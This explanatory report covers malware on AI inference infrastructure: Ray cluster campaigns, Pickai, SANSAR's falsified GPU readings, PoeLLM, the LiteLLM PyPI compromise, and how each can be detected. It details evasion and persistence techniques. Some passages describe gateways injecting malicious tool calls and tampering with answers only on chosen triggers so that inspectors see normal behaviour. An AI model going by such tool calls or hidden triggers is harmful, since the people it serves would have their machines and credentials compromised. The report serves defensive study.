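# Persistent malware and spyware on machines that run AI models for others

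## How AI models run on machines the user does not control

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running a trained model is called inference. Inference on a large model takes more memory and processing power than most people own, so most users send their text to someone else's machine. A node is any machine that runs all or part of a model to answer requests. Its operator is the person or company that runs it, and its client is the person or program whose requests it answers.

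Clients usually cannot see inside the node that runs the model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe a visibility gap in which clients supply data and settings but have no evidence that the answer came from the computation that should have produced it. Malicious code on the node can read what clients send and change what they get back, and the clients may never find out.

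### The path of a request

When a programmer's coding assistant sends a question to a model, the connection is encrypted only between the programmer's computer and the next machine. That machine is often a gateway, a server that receives requests for many models, passes them on, and usually holds the keys used to pay for them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway ends the client's encrypted session and opens a new one to the model's provider. Between the two sessions, the gateway holds everything in plain text, including the prompt, the answer, any passwords or keys in the traffic, and the tool calls, which are instructions from the model that the assistant carries out on the programmer's computer. Gateways normally work this way, so the exposure does not require a bug or break-in.

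Some gateways also process the prompt to choose a node. *Lodestar* (2026) describes a gateway that splits the prompt into tokens, the word fragments that models work with, and checks which nodes have recently processed text that begins the same way, because those nodes can reuse part of their earlier work.

*Flama* (2026), which documents a framework for building model-serving software, describes how such software handles a request on the node. The software first parses the request into a list of messages. A chat template, a small program stored with the model, arranges those messages into the text that the model reads, and a tokenizer turns the text into tokens. The engine then generates new tokens, and a decoder turns them back into words. The chat template is easy to overlook, but it usually comes from outside with the model, handles every chat request, and can add words that neither the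 client nor the operator wrote.

The arithmetic happens on GPUs, the chips that hold the weights while the model runs. Each layer of the model passes intermediate numbers, called activations, to the next. Anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn tokens back into words, so converting text to tokens hides little. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference, assumes that the service provider can see anything sent to an ordinary GPU and anything computed there.

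Data from a request can also remain after the request is finished. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of the serving system at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes saved state from earlier prompts spread over GPU memory, the node's local memory, a remote cache and external storage. Saving this state reduces the computation needed for similar requests, but it also means that material derived from a prompt may be stored on machines that had no part in answering it.

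The answer returns by the same route, as readable text in the serving software and then in the gateway. The operating system and the firmware run beneath this software. The operating system manages the memory of every ordinary program on the machine, and the firmware is software stored in the hardware's chips that starts before the operating system.

| Component | Form in which it handles the request | What someone who controls it could change |
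|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Plain text, in both directions | The prompt, the choice of model, the answer |
| Serving software | Plain text and tokens | The prompt, the settings, the answer |
| Chat template | Plain text of the prompt | The instructions that the model reads |
| Weights | Activations | How the model responds, always or only to certain inputs |
| GPU memory | Tokens and activations | The computation, while the model stays loaded |
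| Operating system | Anything in the machine's ordinary memory or on its disks | Everything above that runs on the same machine |
| Firmware | Whatever passes through its device | The operating system, as it starts |

### Who controls the machine

When a company runs models on its own cluster, a group of linked machines, its engineers control everything from the operating system up, and the clients are its own staff or customers. If the client and the operator work for the same firm, they have little reason to distrust each other. The remaining risk is that outsiders can reach the cluster. Many clusters use Ray, a program that distributes jobs across machines. Ray's job service runs whatever it receives, so if it is unprotected, anyone who can reach it can submit a job.

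On a rented server, the customer chooses the model and the serving software, while the provider owns the hardware and, in a typical cloud, runs the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) describes a small setup of this kind, in which 15 models ran on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, rented through RunPod and reached through an encrypted tunnel. The tunnel protected text in transit, but not once it reached the rented machine. *Tyche* (2025), a proposal for isolating programs in the cloud, assumes that no party trusts another. The user does not trust the cloud provider or the model's owner with prompts, the model's owner does not trust the user or the cloud provider with the weights, and the cloud provider does not trust the user or the model's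 owner.

A reseller, or relay, controls only a gateway. People buy from one for lower prices, easier payment, or access to models not sold in their region, according to Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *What the Middleman Delivers*. The reseller chooses which upstream service gets the request and in what form. The client can inspect the answers and the account records, but normally not what the reseller forwarded. Resellers can also buy from other resellers, and Wu and colleagues note that it may then be unclear which intermediary caused a fault in the final answer. Entering the business takes little effort because ready-made software exists. One popular template has been downloaded 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

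In the remaining arrangement no single operator has the whole model. Independent owners each run a few consecutive layers, and the client's request passes through all of them. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) treats the model as a chain of functions:

$$h_0 = E(x), \qquad h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K, \qquad p = D(h_K)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $p$ gives the probability of every possible next token. The client keeps $E$, which turns tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), and $D$, which turns the last activations into probabilities. Worker $i$, one of the $K$ owners, receives the activations $h_{i-1}$, runs them through its own layers $f_i$ and sends the result $h_i$ on. Each $h_i$ holds one vector for every token of input. The client then picks a token and feeds it back through the chain, repeating until the answer is complete.

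Each worker receives numbers computed from the prompt, not the prompt's text. Each function in the chain takes the previous one's output as its input, so a single worker that returns false activations can change the whole answer, even if the others are honest. The client would have to trust $K$ strangers, whereas renting a server requires trusting one company.

### Three attackers and two harms

An intruder is an outsider who gains control of a node without the operator's consent. Servers that run AI software have become a routine target. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a single operation has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, most of them apparently running vulnerable versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM, a gateway, and Ollama, which runs models. The attackers used the servers to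 mine cryptocurrency and look for new victims. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, who found the operation, think attackers value these servers partly as a source of intelligence and partly because they are exposed to the internet and have known flaws.

A dishonest operator doesn't need to break into the machine, and people who design defences disagree about how dishonest to expect an operator to be. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes a cloud provider that runs the model faithfully but reads whatever it can, because any detected tampering would destroy the customer trust its business depends on. Jin and colleagues assume a provider that may serve a worse model, build in biases or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that lets an attacker control the model's answers.

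Fear of exposure gives a large cloud company some commercial reason to behave honestly, but it gives much less to an obscure reseller, which can close and reopen under a new name. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu et al., 2026) examined 428 gateways of this kind and found that nine inserted malicious tool calls. Fear of exposure also deters only what can be detected, so it gives a provider a reason to leave answers alone but no comparable reason to refrain from copying prompts if nobody can catch it.

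A supplier can compromise a node without touching it, by hiding something in the serving software, a library inside it or a model file that an honest operator then installs. Researchers have found malicious programs disguised as models, datasets and AI applications on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) includes such a supplier among the attackers it tests against, one who provides a crafted model file to an otherwise unmodified engine. Outside software can also do damage without malice. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on threats to systems built on language models, describes how a problem with an open-source component once led ChatGPT to leak users' names, email addresses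 and payment details.

Clients soon find it hard to tell a misbehaving provider from an intruder. An intruder who takes over the operating system has roughly the same powers as the operator, which is why Jin and colleagues treat a misbehaving provider and a compromised one as the same adversary.

One of the two forms of harm is an altered answer. Jin and colleagues define an answer as genuine if it results from running the prompt through all the layers of the agreed model with the agreed weights. An answer is not genuine if the model was swapped, the output invented or the arithmetic tampered with. An altered answer does more damage when the client is a program that acts on it. Xie and colleagues point out that a single altered command in a tool call is enough to run an attacker's code on the programmer's computer. They also describe tampering that starts only after a chosen tool name, keyword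 or number of requests, so an inspector who sends a limited set of test questions sees normal behaviour.

The other harm is that malware can copy data, including prompts, answers, keys and sometimes the weights. Copying leaves no trace in the answer, because the answer depends on the prompt, the template, the weights, the settings and a random draw, and copying changes none of these. Even a client who compared thousands of answers with those from a perfect reference copy of the model would not detect the copying. Wu and colleagues ran such comparisons on 20 resellers and reported that their method could not measure stored conversations, misused keys or break-ins at the gateway, since a relay can keep every message and still return correct answers. Any evidence would be in the node's files, its outgoing traffic or the later use of a stolen key, and the client normally sees none of these except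 perhaps the last.

### How long malicious code stays

Persistence is the ability of malicious code to survive a restart, an update or a reinstallation. More persistent code requires more drastic cleaning.

The weakest foothold is a running process. *Decentralized Threat*, by the security company Akamai, describes an attack on a decoy AI server that the company had set up. The installer placed a program in storage that exists only in the machine's memory, started it, and wiped the file, so nothing reached the disk. A scheduled task checked every 15 minutes whether the program was still running and relaunched it if not, so stopping the process was not enough to end the infection. But the relaunched copy was also in memory, so restarting the machine should have ended it, at least until the attacker returned through the same opening.

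Changes to a loaded model can be just as short-lived. *Tangram* (2025) describes services that load a model onto a GPU when a request arrives and remove it after a brief idle period. An attacker who altered only the weights in GPU memory would lose the change when the model is removed, because the next load starts from the stored copy. Such tampering is semi-persistent, meaning it lasts only while the process runs or the model stays loaded.

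Malware installed as a start-up service survives restarts because the operating system launches it each time. In the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, attackers on companies' Ray clusters disguised such services as health-check or network components, according to Wiz's *cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed ray ai infrastructure*. Reinstalling the operating system removes them.

Malware can also hide one level further down, in the boot image, a small temporary system that Linux loads before its normal one. The intruders behind the SANSAR malware stored a loader there along with a rootkit, which is code that hides itself and other programs from the operating system's own tools. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the rootkit can therefore load again whenever the machine starts from that image. An operator who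 checks only the ordinary start-up files will miss it.

Content hidden in a model file can survive a wipe of the machine, because operators often copy the same models back afterward. Akamai's decoy also received such an attempt, a request to create a custom model whose template contained code to execute. Unlike a start-up service, a model file can spread the hidden content to everyone who downloads it.

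Malware is hardest to remove from firmware. LoJax, which the security company ESET described in 2018, wrote itself into the chip that holds a computer's start-up firmware, so it survived reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard disk. AI servers start up from the same kind of chip, though LoJax was not aimed at them.

The deeper malware sits in a machine, the less the operator can rely on what the machine reports about itself, and a remote client has even less evidence. The main way to give the client something to check is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software the machine has loaded and the client compares it with the version it expects.

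## Malware found on AI servers: Pickai, ShadowRay 2.0 and SANSAR

Security companies have been finding malware on working AI servers since late 2023. Most of it mines cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by running huge numbers of calculations. The intruders mainly want processors and show little interest in the models, but their access would often let them copy users' requests or alter the models' answers.

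### How Ray lets a stranger run code

ShadowRay 2.0 and SANSAR got in through Ray, the open-source program that many clusters use to distribute jobs. A job can be any program. Ray's scheduler divides the job into tasks and places each task on a machine with free processors or GPUs.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), written for the security company Oligo, examines Ray's job interface, which requires no password or other proof of identity. This is convenient on a closed network that only a company's engineers can reach. If the interface is exposed to the internet, strangers can use it too, without exploiting any programming error, because Ray is working as designed.

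Ray's maintainers therefore dispute that this is a vulnerability, and they tell users in the documentation to enforce security outside the cluster. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists it anyway. In November 2025 no fixed version was available, so an operator who installed every update could still be open to attack. The maintainers are right that a service for running other people's code needs a security boundary around it, but many operators deploy Ray without one. By November 2025, attackers had been exploiting this for about two years.

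### ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo disclosed attacks on Ray in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. In early November 2025 it found a different group using the same opening, possibly since September 2024. This group sent small test jobs to Ray servers across the internet that made each server contact an outside tracking service, so the attackers could see which servers would run a stranger's code. When a later job failed, the attackers found the reason in Ray's log, corrected the job and sent it again. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from comments in the code that a language model had probably written much of it.

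The attackers needed no further flaw or password to reach the rest of a cluster. Ray lets users choose which machine runs a task, for example to keep the task close to its data. The attackers' program got the list of active machines from Ray and sent a copy of the malware to each. Infected clusters then searched the internet for other open Ray clusters and attacked them, so the campaign grew without much central scanning.

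To avoid notice, the malware claimed about 60% of a cluster's processors and left the rest for the owner's work. On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, about 60% of the machines ran at full load. The average load across the cluster might have looked like ordinary heavy use, but alerts on individual machines would have detected hundreds at their limit. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimate that renting that cluster would cost more than $3 million a year.

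The malware also renamed its processes after parts of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a network filtering service. It encrypted its mining traffic and sent it through the port that secure websites use. On machines with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use even though 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the low figure to the miner running as a separate subprocess, so the attackers didn't have to tamper with the dashboard to make it misleading.

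The attackers kept the malware in place in several ways, so removing one left the others. A scheduled task downloaded a script from the code-hosting site GitLab every 15 minutes and ran it, so an operator who deleted only the miner could expect it to return at the next run. The attackers also installed start-up services, added commands to the file that runs when a user opens a command line, and gave themselves a login key for the root account, which has full control of the machine.

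The scheduled task made the attackers dependent on a public website. GitLab removed their account on November 5, 2025, after Oligo reported it. By November 10 the attackers were distributing the malware from GitHub instead. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, and they opened another within two hours. The takedowns interrupted the supply of new versions but couldn't remove login keys already on the infected machines.

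### Pickai

Pickai, a backdoor that reached servers through the image-generation program ComfyUI, had a simpler purpose and was harder to remove. XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, detected it on March 17, 2025, when attackers were using flaws in ComfyUI to deliver programs disguised as settings files. XLab's *Pickai* describes what the backdoor did once it had infected a machine.

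If Pickai had root access, it copied itself to five places under names resembling ordinary system components. It registered each copy with both mechanisms that Linux systems use to start services, creating ten services. Without root access, it created five services. Any surviving copy could restore the infection, so an operator had to find all of them.

Pickai made its copies harder to find by giving each one the same modification date as a standard system program, so sorting files by date would not bring the new ones to the top. It also added random data to the end of each copy. Security tools often recognise a malicious file by its hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The random data gave every copy a different hash, so searching for one copy's hash would not find the others.

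XLab also found Pickai samples on the website of Rubick.ai, which supplies AI tools to more than 200 online retail brands. It reported this to Rubick.ai on May 3, 2025, and received no reply. XLab warned that an infection there could spread to the company's customers, but it doesn't report that any were infected this way.

### Exposed servers and infected servers

The numbers in reports on these campaigns differ a hundredfold or more, partly because they measure different things. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in one passage and more than 200,000 in another. These figures come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and include honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo confirmed that some of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised but gives no total for infections.

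The number of exposed servers is also a poor guide to the number of machines at risk, because a single open job interface may control more than a thousand machines, as in the cluster above, or just one computer with nothing valuable on it.

XLab counted at least 695 servers infected with Pickai. The malware carried a fixed list of control servers, from which it took orders. One of the domain names on the list was unregistered, so XLab registered it and recorded which machines made contact. XLab's domain was the last one Pickai tried, and infected machines reached it only if the other servers failed to respond, so the true total was probably higher. On two days in April and May 2025, more than 400 machines made contact, which XLab thinks is close to the number active on a normal day. The attackers then added a new domain and registered it for five years.

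The PoeLLM count is larger and comes from network traffic. Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, uncovered the mining operation of more than 3,400 servers that used this malware. The researchers found it in early June 2026 while investigating a flaw in a different product, when a compromised machine contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning for new victims.

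According to Help Net Security, machines infected with PoeLLM found its control server by reading a poem on GitHub. The malware converted four words from fixed places in the poem into the four numbers of the server's address. The attacker could move the network to a new server by editing those words, and did so 11 times after April 13, 2026. An operator reviewing the traffic would have seen only a request to GitHub, a popular site for programmers.

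The campaign lasted for months even though a fix was available for the flaw it most likely used to get into the LiteLLM gateway. The fix dates from April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Three of the 12 known control servers were still working when Lumen published its findings, and the malware was still infecting new machines. Lumen could block traffic to those servers on its own network, but it couldn't clean the victims' machines.

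Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes a Linux backdoor that may be related. It also finds its control server through a four-line poem and protects other malware on the machine. It has five ways of returning after a restart, one of which is a line added to the user's Python scripts. This would matter on AI servers, where much of the software is in Python and operators carry their scripts from one installation to the next. According to the post, recent versions also pose as a source of models for Ollama, a program that runs AI models, and use the download to place a mining library outside Ollama's model folder. The evidence is weak, because the post appeared on a personal blog and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the analysis and wrote it up.

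### SANSAR and the false GPU readings

The intruders behind SANSAR altered the software that operators normally use to check GPU usage when they suspect cryptocurrency mining. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, observed the attack in late October 2026, and The Hacker News reported its findings the following month.

The intruders entered through an exposed Ray job agent, which accepts jobs. They first ran NVIDIA's status tool and sent the list of GPUs to an outside server, so they knew what hardware they had reached before they installed anything. Another job opened a remote command line. They then added a login key to the account, so closing the Ray interface at that point would not have shut them out.

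After obtaining root access, the intruders installed a rootkit as a kernel module, which is code that runs as part of the kernel, and gave it a name that suggested temperature management. The rootkit hid selected processes and folders and removed entries from the machine's list of network connections. It could reload from the boot image at each start. It may also have been able to survive kernel updates, because the intruders built it with a standard Linux tool that normally rebuilds modules when the operator installs a new kernel.

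The main SANSAR program received commands through Tor, a network that hides the route of internet traffic. It started one miner for ordinary processors and another for GPUs. A separate backdoor looked up the address of its control server in a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. No hosting company could delete that record the way GitLab and GitHub had deleted the ShadowRay 2.0 accounts.

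The intruders replaced the NVIDIA Management Library, which monitoring programs use to read GPU load, temperature and power, with an altered version. It left the miner out of the list of processes and gave GPU use as 0%. It returned a random temperature between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and a random power reading between 100 and 200 watts. Random values look more natural than fixed ones because real readings vary from moment to moment.

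The monitoring program could be genuine, up to date and correctly configured and still give false output. Reinstalling it wouldn't help if it went on using the altered library. *Unmasking the unseen*, a review of Linux rootkits, distinguishes those that change ordinary programs, for example by substituting a library, from those that run inside the kernel with the highest privileges. SANSAR used both methods. It falsified GPU readings with the library, and information about processes, folders and connections with the kernel module. An operator who suspected the GPU readings and checked the list of running processes would therefore have seen false information there too.

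A compromised node's reports about itself are not evidence that it is clean, but they can expose the intruder if they contradict something the operator knows independently. If the operator has sent the node a large batch of requests, the GPUs must be working, so a reading of 0% use during the batch must be wrong. A GPU reported as idle while its power use jumps between 100 and 200 watts should also raise some suspicion. Both checks depend on somebody looking for a contradiction, and an automatic alarm that triggers only on high GPU use would not have gone off.

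Attackers can also stop the readings altogether. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reported a flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a program that passes GPU readings to monitoring systems. Hundreds of exposed GPU servers were vulnerable. Operators should treat missing readings as an alarm, because a crash can otherwise hide a miner as effectively as a false reading.

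### What the intruders took

The most obvious loss was computing power. The economic reason, according to Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet*, is that GPUs bought for generating images can mine cryptocurrency when idle. The attackers in that case also tried to use the servers to relay other people's internet traffic. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used some compromised servers to flood websites with connections.

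Groups competing for the same Ray clusters killed each other's miners, and the scripts in ShadowRay 2.0 looked for any process using more than 25% of a processor. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the competing groups often ended legitimate work as well, so clients could lose service.

Credentials were probably worth more to some intruders than the mining. On the ShadowRay 2.0 machines, the attackers found and copied a password that gave full control of a company's production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw cloud access keys and other security tokens there. One server had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers could also read users' requests to the applications running on the clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the intruders had access to the requests and the archive, but not that they copied all of this data.

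The evidence on Pickai should be read with the same caution. XLab named the malware after a pickpocket because it considered stealing sensitive AI data to be the malware's main function. But the program accepted only two kinds of instruction, to run a command or to open a remote command line. XLab saw the attackers open remote command lines on June 6, 2025, but didn't learn what they did with them.

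Neither Lumelsky and Elbaz nor XLab describes intruders changing a model's answers. The Hacker News lists no SANSAR component that acts on a model, and Help Net Security lists PoeLLM's functions as mining, remote access, scanning and attacks on other machines. Attackers who install miners also have a good reason to leave answers alone, since strange answers would lead clients to complain and the operator to investigate.

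There is no evidence that the intruders in ShadowRay 2.0 and SANSAR tampered with the models' answers, though they could have. This is limited reassurance, because the researchers studied files, processes and network traffic, and none of the accounts describes comparing the infected servers' answers with those of a clean copy of the model. An intruder with root access could have changed the instructions sent to the model for a few selected clients, and the methods that uncovered these campaigns would probably have missed it.

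### Detection from outside the node

Most security software runs on the machine it protects and looks for files or behaviour it recognises. Elastic Security Labs' *Hooked on Linux* tested how well file recognition works on rootkits by submitting ten Linux rootkits to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. On average, about 30 of the 66 programs flagged the original file. After the researchers added a single meaningless byte to the end, the average fell to about 18. After they removed the labels that programmers leave in a finished program, it fell to about 10. Neither change affects what the rootkit does. The attackers behind Pickai used the first trick, adding random data to the malware.

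Monitoring behaviour is harder to evade, but attackers adapt to that too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes a 2026 campaign, not specific to AI servers, in which intruders gained root access and then switched to ordinary accounts because root activity triggers alerts. Logs are more useful if the machine sends them elsewhere as it creates them, because an intruder can stop new entries but can't erase those already sent.

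The equipment that supplies electricity to a rack can measure how much each server draws, and malware on a server can't change that measurement. If a miner kept each of a server's eight GPUs at 400 watts, SANSAR's library would report a total of 800 to 1,600 watts, while the GPUs were really drawing 3,200. The difference would be hard to miss on a server that should be idle. It would be easier to overlook on a busy one, where the operator expects high consumption and would need to compare power with the number of requests served. The same measurement would have exposed the GPU miner that Ray's dashboard missed in ShadowRay 2.0, and probably PoeLLM's miners. It would not have caught Pickai, which mostly waited for commands and used almost no power.

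SANSAR's rootkit could hide a connection from the list on the infected machine, but the data still had to pass through a network switch or firewall, where it could be monitored. A node that only answers requests has few reasons to open outside connections, so an operator can list the permitted destinations and investigate traffic to any others. This would have caught Pickai, which requested commands every two minutes without encryption, and the scanning by machines infected with ShadowRay 2.0 or PoeLLM. SANSAR's Tor traffic should also have stood out because its destination was not approved, although the toolkit included a program that can disguise such traffic.

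This method is harder to apply to GitHub and GitLab, because operators often permit them for legitimate downloads. Stolen text is also hard to detect, since a prompt is only a few thousand bytes and a copy could go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. Copying the 240-gigabyte archive would have been much easier to see.

An operator can check for a rootkit by shutting the server down, reading its disk from a clean machine and comparing the contents with those of a trusted installation. The rootkit can't hide anything then because it isn't running. For SANSAR, the comparison must include the boot image, where the extra loader and kernel module would appear. Linux machines commonly build their own boot images to suit their hardware, so the images on two healthy machines may differ. The operator therefore has to compare the individual files inside the image with those that the installed software should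 have produced.

Pickai's random data would not hide it from this check, because the operator is looking for files that don't belong and doesn't need to recognise the malware. The check would also find the extra services from ShadowRay 2.0. It would miss malware that exists only in memory, and shutting the machine down would destroy the evidence of that malware unless someone captured the memory first.

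Wiping the disk and reinstalling from a clean image can remove malware without the operator having to find every copy, though it does not detect infections. It would have removed all the methods of persistence that XLab describes for Pickai, as well as SANSAR's altered library and boot image. It would not remove malware in firmware, but no account of these campaigns mentions any. The operator also has to avoid restoring infected scripts from a backup and fix the weakness that let the attacker in, since an exposed Ray interface would leave the new installation as vulnerable as the old one.

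Only the operator, or the company that owns the building and the network, can run these checks, so a remote client has to rely on them. Even after a thorough rebuild, the intruder still has any stolen credentials. The database password taken in ShadowRay 2.0 would still have worked after the company wiped every machine in the cluster, until somebody changed it.

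## LiteLLM: theft of keys and prompts at the gateway

ShadowRay 2.0 and SANSAR targeted machines with valuable processors. A gateway usually runs no model and needs no GPU, so it is much less useful to a miner. But it holds the keys to paid models run by other companies. In 2026, attackers repeatedly tried to steal those keys from LiteLLM, a gateway that PoeLLM also appears to have exploited.

### What LiteLLM holds

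Each AI provider has its own interface and its own keys. LiteLLM, an open-source program from the company BerriAI, lets an application send every request in one format and translates the requests for more than 100 providers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two ways to run it, as a library inside another program or as a server that all of a company's staff and applications share. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, the security company Wiz found LiteLLM in roughly a third of the cloud environments in its data.

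A shared server keeps the provider keys in one place. The administrator gives each person or team a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and can have its own spending limit. If someone leaks a virtual key, the administrator can cancel it without changing the provider keys. This is safer than copying the provider keys to every laptop, but the server must be able to read all of them, because it attaches the right one to each request it forwards.

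The server also holds the password to its database and a master key, which gives full control of the gateway. LiteLLM encrypts provider keys in the database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same server. Every prompt and answer passes through the server, which may keep them in its logs. An intruder who controls the server gets every employee's access, rather than only the access of one employee whose virtual key was stolen.

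### The malicious package of March 2026

Developers install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python software, about 15 to 20 million times a week. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

The attack began five days earlier with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, which searched the machines it ran on for more credentials. The group then used those credentials to compromise other projects.

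LiteLLM's build system, which tests the software and publishes new versions, ran Trivy as one of its security checks. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses: all the build steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing new versions, and the system did not specify which version of Trivy to use. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read the publishing keys. The attackers used the keys to upload their own versions directly to PyPI. They never altered the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

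Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. The maintainers' notice, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between the upload and the quarantine, with the first report from a user after 1 hour and 19 minutes. If the maintainers were right, PyPI would have quarantined the package before anyone had reported it. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is more credible. Despite their shorter estimate, the maintainers advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check.

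PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack and estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching whichever version was newest. The number of infected machines is unknown. One automated build system can download the same package many times, and a download doesn't prove that the code ran.

The code searched each machine for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and operators often put keys in them. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Only the attackers could decrypt the data, so a company that had recorded its outgoing traffic still couldn't work out what it had lost. *We Detonated the Real LiteLLM Malware on EC2* (Cheikh) describes a test of the real packages on a disposable server with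 decoy credentials, in which the damage took about three seconds.

The malware installed a start-up service that remained after the package was removed and contacted the attackers' server for more programs. If the machine belonged to a cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines, the malware also read the cluster's stored passwords and tried to install the same service on every machine in the cluster.

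In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was part of the shared server and ran when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads each time it starts, so any Python program on the machine would launch the malware, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

This second method led to the discovery. The malware started a new Python process to do its work, the new process read the same file and started another, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), written by the company that found the malware, describes this as a bug in the attackers' code. FutureSearch received that version because a plugin for the code editor Cursor needed LiteLLM and downloaded it automatically. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery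 to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch.

Without the bug, the attack might have lasted much longer. Version 1.82.7 did not have the bug. It was released 13 minutes before 1.82.8, but FutureSearch added it to its warning only at 12:30 UTC, after investigating 1.82.8. Someone also tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated accounts spammed the public GitHub discussion, and the project owner's account closed it.

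### Eighty-six seconds in an inference container

Attackers can steal credentials from the machines that run models just as quickly. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026), both security researchers at Microsoft, reconstructed an attack on a cluster in Azure, the company's cloud. They presented the case on March 9, two weeks before the LiteLLM attack, so it involved a different malicious package. They don't name the package or the victim.

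The package arrived in a container that was answering requests to an AI model. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others on the same machine. The code then obtained credentials for the cloud account from the instance metadata service, an internal address that provides them to programs on a cloud machine, and sent them out of the cluster. This took 86 seconds from the package's arrival, although Sharma and Sedai do not give the time of each step. The attackers used no software vulnerability and didn't need to break out of the container.

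The attack set off no alarm because each step looked normal. Containers that run AI software install Python packages thousands of times a day, and legitimate programs request cloud credentials from the same address in the same form. Alerts on either event would go off constantly, so security teams learn to ignore them. A rule that triggered only when a new package requested credentials and then contacted an unfamiliar destination would produce fewer false alarms. It would also have to block the connection automatically, since nobody can investigate an alert in 86 seconds.

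One such container can hold credentials for the cluster's internal services, for the system that builds and publishes software, and for the cloud account. Sharma and Sedai add that containers on GPU machines often need special privileges, so an intruder in the container frequently controls the whole machine without further attack. That intruder could read the requests of every client the machine served.

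### Keys taken from running gateways

The March attackers collected any credentials they found on a machine. In August 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion into a LiteLLM server by attackers who knew where the gateway stored its keys.

Microsoft thinks the attackers probably entered through the flaw CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools, and users can test a connection before saving it. For some connections, the test starts a program that the user names, and vulnerable versions would start any program. The test required a login, but a second flaw, in the web software that LiteLLM is built on, could let a stranger skip the login. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the vulnerable versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

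The intruders read the gateway's environment variables, picked out values that looked like keys or passwords, and sent them out. If one method failed, the code tried two others. The intruders used one of the stolen values, the database password, to copy the tables that held the provider settings and virtual keys from the gateway's database. They also prepared the server for mining and removed other groups' miners. To keep their access, they added a login key to an ordinary service account and marked some of their files as unchangeable, so that an administrator couldn't simply delete them.

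Microsoft investigated another intrusion in RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from a company's documents. The attackers inserted code into the part of RAGFlow that saves provider keys. Whenever an administrator entered a key, the code sent a copy to the attackers, and it loaded again each time RAGFlow started. Replacing the keys through RAGFlow would have sent the attackers the new ones too, so the operator has to clean the server first.

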